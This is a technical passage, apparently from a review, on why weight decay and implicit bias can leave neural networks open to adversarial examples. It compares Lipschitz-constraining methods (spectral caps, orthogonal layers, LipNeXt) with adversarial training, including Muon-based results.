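For a linear classifier, the solution is the boundary furthest from the nearest training points, which is as robust on those points as a linear boundary can be. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that this fails with one hidden layer. Their example has d inputs and d training examples, each of which is zero except for one coordinate equal to √d. Half the examples belong to each class. With d = 100, the non-zero coordinate is 10. Both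 of the following networks have one hidden unit per training example, with an output weight of 1 or −1 according to its class:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight of each unit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 204 | 101 |
| Norm product, here equal to the global Lipschitz constant | 2 | 1 |
| Size of the score at every training example | 1 | 1 |
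| Local Lipschitz constant within distance 1 of a training example | 0.2 | 1 |
| Shortest change that reaches the boundary | 5 | 1.4 |

The second network has smaller weights, a smaller norm product and a smaller global constant, and it gives the same scores on the training data, but it is more than three times as easy to fool. In the first network, the negative biases keep every unit off except the one that matches the example, and a small change can't switch the others on. In the second, all the other units are at the point of switching on, so an attacker can activate 50 of them at once with a tiny change to each coordinate. If the penalty left out the biases, the second network would still have the smaller sum, 101 against 104. The example contradicts step 3 of the four-step argument, that a smaller global constant means smaller local ones.

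Vardi and colleagues prove a general result for m training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other. If the smaller class makes up at least a share c of the examples, every candidate solution of the maximum-margin problem is vulnerable to a change of size at most of the order of

√(d / (c²m))

whatever the width of the network. The same change, up to its sign, flips every training example. A robust network also exists, for which the attacker needs a change of the order of √d, comparable to the length of the inputs. If m grows in proportion to d, the fragile networks fall to changes whose size doesn't grow with d at all.

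The theorem requires fewer training examples than the number of input dimensions, d, but Vardi and colleagues' experiments used up to d^1.5 examples, with d between 100 and 1,000. They trained networks on random points with random labels. Moving the points with the smallest margins along a single direction still flipped their predicted labels, and these points made up at least 92% of the data. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units had almost no effect. However, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which is far lower than usual in practice.

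### New inputs and clustered data

These results concern robustness on the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended them to new inputs from k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and the training set must contain at least k · (ln d)² examples. Every candidate solution then classifies new inputs accurately with high probability, but a change of the order of √(d/(c²k)) flips its predictions for almost all of them, where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A network with one unit per cluster is also accurate and withstands changes of up to √d/8, if d is large enough.

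The intuition comes from a linear classifier whose weight vector adds up the means of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones. It responds to all k cluster directions at once, so an attacker can combine small changes along all of them. The robust network responds only to the direction of the nearest cluster. Frei and colleagues show that the candidate solutions, although non-linear, share the linear classifier's weakness.

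If the two classes have equally many clusters, this linear classifier is the one that Tanay and Griffin recommend, with w along the difference between the class means. For perpendicular clusters, the average distance to its boundary is √(d/k), the largest that any linear classifier can achieve, but a non-linear network can do much better. Both results can be true, since weight decay may lead to the most robust linear boundary and still miss the more robust non-linear one.

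The theorem's conditions are hard to meet at realistic input sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 input values. At that size, the conditions allow at most nine clusters, even if the means are exactly perpendicular and 78 apart and each cluster has a radius of about 1. When d is very large, the theorem permits clusters as wide as their means are long, but at d = 3,072 no number of clusters that wide satisfies the conditions.

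Neither paper analyses training with explicit weight decay, but the setting is closely related. At a minimum of an L2-penalised loss, the weights of every first-layer unit are a combination of training inputs, as they are in the candidate solutions. The weights therefore have no component perpendicular to the data, and such a component is the weakness that Melamed and colleagues describe. Removing it doesn't prevent the attacks of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues, because those attacks are themselves combinations of training inputs or cluster means.

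### When the bias is less harmful

A later paper, *Feature Averaging* (2024), attributes the lack of robustness to hidden units that learn an average of several features instead of one each. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that a different activation function can avoid this. They keep the clustered data and the two-layer network but use a polynomial ReLU, which raises a unit's positive values to a power. With small initial weights, each unit should then align with a single cluster, which should make the network both accurate and robust.

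A small calculation suggests why the activation's power matters. Suppose four clusters with the same label have perpendicular means of length 1, and a unit's weight vector also has length 1. With an ordinary ReLU, a unit pointing at one mean outputs 1 for that cluster and 0 for the others, while a unit pointing at the average of all four outputs 0.5 for each, or 2 in total. If the activation cubes its input instead, the averaging unit outputs only 0.125 per cluster, or 0.5 in total, and the specialised unit still outputs 1. The same limit on weight size can therefore favour a fragile network with the ReLU and a robust one with the cubic activation.

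## Does constraining the Lipschitz constant directly work better?

If low sensitivity makes a network robust, limiting it directly should work better than weight decay, which limits it only through the size of the weights. Direct control produces much better robustness certificates. It is less clear whether direct control makes networks harder to attack, because most experiments change something else at the same time. Adversarial training, which sets no limit on the Lipschitz constant, remains the most effective defence against known attacks.

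Brau and colleagues point out that certifiability and robustness are separate properties. A network may be hard to fool even if no one can prove it. A linear classifier has an exact certificate for every input, but the certified radii are tiny if its margins are small. A useful Lipschitz network therefore needs both a known constant and a training method that produces large margins. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) mentions the extreme case of a function that always gives the same output, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and is useless as a classifier.

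### Limiting each layer

Most direct methods act on one weight matrix at a time, but differ in how they change its singular values. The table shows the effect of applying each method once to a matrix with singular values 4, 3 and 0.5. The first two methods shrink by 10%, and the others aim for a limit of 1.

| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 3.6, 2.7, 0.45 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 3.6, 3, 0.5 |
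| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.75, 0.125 |
| Spectral hammer | 1, 3, 0.5 |
| Spectral cap | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Orthogonal projection | 1, 1, 1 |

The spectral-norm penalty is the method that Newhouse and colleagues call spectral weight decay and credit to Yoshida and Miyato (2017). Let v be the input direction that W stretches most, and u the direction in which the result points, both of length 1. The step

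W ← W − λσ₁uvᵀ

multiplies the largest singular value σ₁ by 1 − λ and leaves the others alone. Like ordinary weight decay, it pulls the norm down without setting a limit.

Spectral normalisation does set a limit, but it divides the whole matrix by σ₁, which also shrinks directions that were already within the limit. In the example, the smallest singular value falls to a quarter of its size. A spectral cap reduces only the singular values above the limit. Computing every singular value at every step would be slow, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap with polynomials such as x − αx³. The matrix form, W − αWWᵀW, applies the polynomial to each singular value separately. Their spectral hammer resets only the largest singular value, so the second largest can still exceed the limit, as it does in the table.

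Parseval networks use a similar polynomial to pull all singular values towards 1. After each gradient step, Cisse and colleagues apply

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

which turns a singular value σ into (1 + β)σ − βσ³. A value of 1 stays where it is. With β = 0.1, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.54 and a value of 2 falls to 1.4. Newhouse and colleagues cite an objection to this from Miyato and colleagues (2018), that forcing all singular values towards 1 limits the information the matrix can hold. A square matrix of this kind can't ignore any direction of its input, however irrelevant.

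Newhouse and colleagues compared these methods on a small fully connected network for CIFAR-10, trained with Muon. Spectral normalisation and two versions of the spectral cap came within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay. The other methods, including orthogonal projection, came within 4%. The most accurate networks had limits of about 4 to 6 per matrix, rather than 1.

### Orthogonal layers

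Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, which may outweigh this drawback. The norm-product bound is often loose because one layer stretches directions that the next layer shrinks, and this can't happen when the layers are orthogonal. Luo and colleagues show that rectangular versions also have a Lipschitz constant of 1, although a layer with fewer outputs than inputs has to discard some directions.

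One way to keep a matrix orthogonal during training is to compute it from another matrix A that has no restrictions. Subtracting the transpose gives B = A − Aᵀ, and both of these formulas then produce an orthogonal matrix:

- the matrix exponential, I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 + …
- the Cayley transform, (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹

For a 2 × 2 matrix B with 1 and −1 off the diagonal, the exponential is a rotation by 57.3° and the Cayley transform is a rotation by 53.1°. A third method, Björck orthogonalisation, starts from an ordinary matrix and repeatedly moves it closer to an orthogonal one. Its simplest version is the Parseval step with β = ½, which takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps.

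The activation function also matters. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and if these account for half of a vector's squared length at each layer, ten layers reduce the vector to about 3% of its original length. The Lipschitz bound is still 1, but the network's actual slopes may be far smaller, which also shrinks its margins. GroupSort only reorders the entries, so near almost every input it acts as a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. With square orthogonal layers and a final row of weights of length 1, the gradient of the score therefore has length 1 almost everywhere. Brau and colleagues note that the distance to the decision boundary, which gives exact certificates, has the same property.

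These constructions take a lot of computation, which has kept Lipschitz networks small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report that most earlier ones had at most 32 million parameters and that the gains from larger models levelled off quickly. They update each orthogonal matrix directly by multiplying it by the exponential of a small matrix B of the kind above. The result stays orthogonal because the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. Because B is small, a few terms of the exponential are enough. If B's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, they drop the terms after B²/2, which leaves an error of at most about 0.00002. Once per epoch, they set all singular values back to exactly 1 so that these errors can't accumulate.

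Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution applied to one channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The kernel (½, ½) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but turns the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. A kernel with a single 1 just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position instead of using convolutions, and mixes channels with the orthogonal matrices.

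### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

LipNeXt scales to between 1 and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues report that it improves certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ₂ budget of ε = 1. They also report the best clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with gains that don't level off as the models grow.

An ℓ₂ budget of 1 is small for an ImageNet picture. At the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, it has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of length 1 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one brightness level. An ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, a common budget on ImageNet, can have an ℓ₂ length of about 6.

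Randomised smoothing, the main alternative to Lipschitz networks for ℓ₂ certificates, does not constrain the weights. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the two methods as the current state of the art against ℓ₂ attacks. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and takes a majority vote. The vote shares change gradually as the input moves, even if the underlying network is very steep. Brau and colleagues list as drawbacks that the guarantee is only probabilistic and that it takes many runs of the network. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs one run.

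Adversarial training offers no certificate, but its accuracy under attack is high. On CIFAR-10, the best network of Gowal and colleagues, trained with extra images, reached 65.9% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a wide residual network that classified 91% of clean images from the same dataset correctly, and 70% under ℓ₂ attacks with a budget of 0.5. These figures are upper estimates of robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower estimate, so a gap between them doesn't show which network is more robust.

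A better attack can also lower an upper estimate of robust accuracy, but not a valid certified accuracy. Khan and colleagues report that Croce and Hein tested 49 published defences with their own attack, AutoAttack. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

In 2020, Liang and Huang tested an orthogonal network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. It was 8.4% accurate under attack, compared with 59.5% for adversarial training at the time. This is a poor result for constraining the Lipschitz constant directly, but the network was designed for ℓ₂ attacks. An ℓ∞ attack of this size can have an ℓ₂ length of 1.74, about 3.5 times the limit of 0.5 that Yan and colleagues use for ℓ₂ attacks on the same images.

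Adversarial training has the same weakness when the attack uses a different norm from the one used in training. One of Yan and colleagues' networks, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, was 46.7% accurate under such attacks but only 4.9% accurate under attacks that limited the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm) to 12. A fair comparison therefore has to test each approach under the norm it was designed for.

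### Penalising sensitivity near the data

Local methods try to make a network less sensitive around the training images and leave it free to be steep elsewhere. The simplest adds the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input:

loss(x, y) + β · ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖²

Training can lower this penalty by making the scores larger, without making them less sensitive to the input, because the log-loss becomes flat when the network is confident. With two classes and a margin of 10, the loss changes only 0.000045 times as fast as the margin, so a margin with a gradient of length 1,000 gives a loss gradient of length only 0.045.

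Penalising the Jacobian of the scores closes this loophole. Khan and colleagues cite a method by Hoffman and colleagues (2019) that estimates the size of the Jacobian J using a random unit vector v in the space of the C scores. On average, ‖vᵀJ‖² equals the squared Frobenius norm of J divided by C. One backward pass through the network therefore gives an estimate, whereas computing the full Jacobian takes one pass per class.

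Both penalties look only at the training image itself. Take

f(x) = 100 · max(0, x − 0.01)

and a training input at x = 0. The slope there is 0, so neither penalty has any effect, but a change of 0.03 raises the output by 2. TRADES avoids this by searching the whole ball around the image:

loss(f(x), y) + β · [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here D measures how much the predicted probabilities differ. With ε = 0.03, the search would find the change of 2 in the example. Ordinary adversarial training also searches the ball, but it compares the output on the changed image with the correct label, whereas TRADES compares that output with the output on the original image. This makes the TRADES penalty closer to a limit on the local Lipschitz constant.

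Yang and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation lowered the local Lipschitz constant about 15-fold compared with ordinary training, adversarial training 16-fold, and the strongest version of TRADES 32-fold. But gradient regularisation gave only about half the accuracy under attack that adversarial training did. This may be because a gradient penalty suppresses slopes in every direction, including those that help to tell the classes apart, while adversarial training limits only changes that make the prediction worse.

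Khan and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test, because it limits sensitivity without training on adversarial examples. Their classifiers turn an image into a list of features and then classify them. During training, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each image and penalise the feature network if its output changes by more than L times the length of the noise. If the feature network's local Lipschitz constant really is L, and the classifier tolerates changes of size ε in the features, the whole model tolerates changes of size ε/L in the image.

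On MNIST, the best model with this penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 0.20, while accuracy essentially collapsed in all models without it. Limiting sensitivity therefore helped. The result is still well below the 89% that Mądry and colleagues reached on MNIST with adversarial training, although the architectures and attacks differ.

Random noise is a weak test of the worst case. In 784 dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/28 of its length along the steepest direction, so a network could be many times steeper than L in that direction and most samples would not reveal it. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness as empirical, not certified.

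### Weight decay as a hard limit

With Muon, a weight decay of strength λ keeps each matrix's spectral norm at or below 1/λ, provided that it starts there. Yan and colleagues give a bound for a matrix that starts with any norm, where α is the learning rate and t the number of steps:

‖W_t‖₂ ≤ (1 − αλ)^t · ‖W₀‖₂ + (1 − (1 − αλ)^t) / λ

The influence of the initial weights fades, halving about every 350 steps for α = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, and the rest of the weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1/λ. In practice, the singular values of Muon's update are only approximately 1. If they can reach 1 + e, the limit rises to (1 + e)/λ.

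With λ = 0.1, the limit on each matrix's norm is 10, which is still loose. Lowering it to 1 would take λ = 1, and every step would then shrink all the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate. Newhouse and colleagues avoid this with spectral caps, which act strongly only on singular values near the limit. They prove that one version keeps the norm within the limit if the cap's strength matches Muon's learning rate.

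They trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text with different optimisers and constraints. With both weight decay and spectral normalisation, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW.

Newhouse and colleagues also tested two of the CIFAR-10 networks against adversarial changes to the images, measured in the ℓ₂ norm. One network was trained with Muon and a cap of 3 on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the other with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1. Both classified about 45% of clean images correctly, but the Lipschitz bound was 15.2 for the capped network and 7,618.8 for the other. The capped network's accuracy fell more slowly as the changes grew larger.

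These bounds use the root mean square of a vector's entries as its size. For 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, dividing by √(3072/10), or 17.5, converts them to ordinary ℓ₂ bounds of about 0.87 and 435. Certifying an image against changes of ℓ₂ length 0.5 requires a margin of 0.61 with the first bound and 308 with the second.

The comparison supports constraining the Lipschitz constant directly. The scale of the scores can't explain the difference in robustness, because dividing all scores by the same number doesn't change which attacks succeed. But the two networks also differ in their optimiser and learning rate, and Muon might have produced a more robust network without any cap. Both networks are far less accurate on CIFAR-10 than ordinary convolutional networks, so the result may not hold for those.

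For language models, a small bound costs a lot of accuracy. The table gives results for Newhouse and colleagues' transformers with 145 million parameters, which predict the next token of internet text:

| Limit per matrix | Method | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | Spectral cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 8 | Spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% |
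| 16 | Spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None | Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% |

The model with a limit of 16 needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. The constraint did much less harm on the small Shakespeare task, where a transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a larger published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

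Most of the growth in the large model's bound comes from attention. The model has 24 residual connections, half of them around fully connected blocks, and each adds 1/24 of its block's output to 23/24 of its input. With a limit of 8 per matrix, a fully connected block has a constant of at most 64, so its residual connection multiplies the bound by at most 23/24 + 64/24, or about 3.6. Twelve of these give a factor of about five million, far less than 10¹¹⁰. The bound for attention grows with the square of the size of its inputs, which can grow from layer to layer.

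In practice, the inputs stay much smaller than this calculation allows. In the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The true Lipschitz constant may therefore be far below the bound. Newhouse and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on their language models, so it is unknown whether the constraints made them more robust.

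### Muon in adversarial training

Yan and colleagues combined Muon with adversarial training and compared it with SGD and AdamW. They trained two kinds of residual network and two vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a version of PGD that adapts its step size. These are the accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 after training against the same kind of attack:

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
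|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

Muon beat AdamW on every network, but it beat SGD only on the two wide residual networks. On ImageNet, where the training also included ℓ₁ attacks, accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks was 22.2% with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW.

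Some of these figures may be too high. For WideResNet-34-10, the paper reports three identical accuracies under AutoAttack, which includes several more attacks and would normally lower them at least slightly. The comparison with AdamW may also be unfair, because the paper lists a single initial learning rate of 1.0 for all convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and a rate that suits SGD or Muon can be far too high for AdamW.

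The limit on the norms can't explain Muon's results, because the weights never came near it. With a weight decay λ of 0.0005 and the approximation error in Muon's updates, the limit was about 2,200 per matrix. Yan and colleagues measured the largest spectral norms in three of the networks and found values between about 1 and 55. The norms would reach the limit only if every update pushed in the same direction. If each update pushed a singular value up or down at random by α, the singular value's typical size would settle near √(α/(2λ)). For α = 1, that is about 32, which is within the measured range.

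Smaller measured norms didn't consistently go with greater robustness either. When Yan and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 against both ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ attacks, AdamW produced the smallest norms but the lowest accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks (36.8%, compared with 39.7% for Muon and 40.8% for SGD). In WideResNet-34-10 and ViT-B, AdamW had the largest norms. They suggest that the balance between a matrix's singular values may matter more than their size. In PreActResNet-18, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest was about 5 with Muon, similar with SGD, and about 50 with AdamW. This is only a correlation across three optimisers, which also differ in how quickly they reduce the training loss.

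Yan and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It imposes no comparable limit on the norms, yet on WideResNet-34-10 it reached 46.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, close to Muon's 46.7%. To isolate the effect of the limit, an experiment would have to use Muon throughout and vary only the limit, down to values low enough to restrict the weights.
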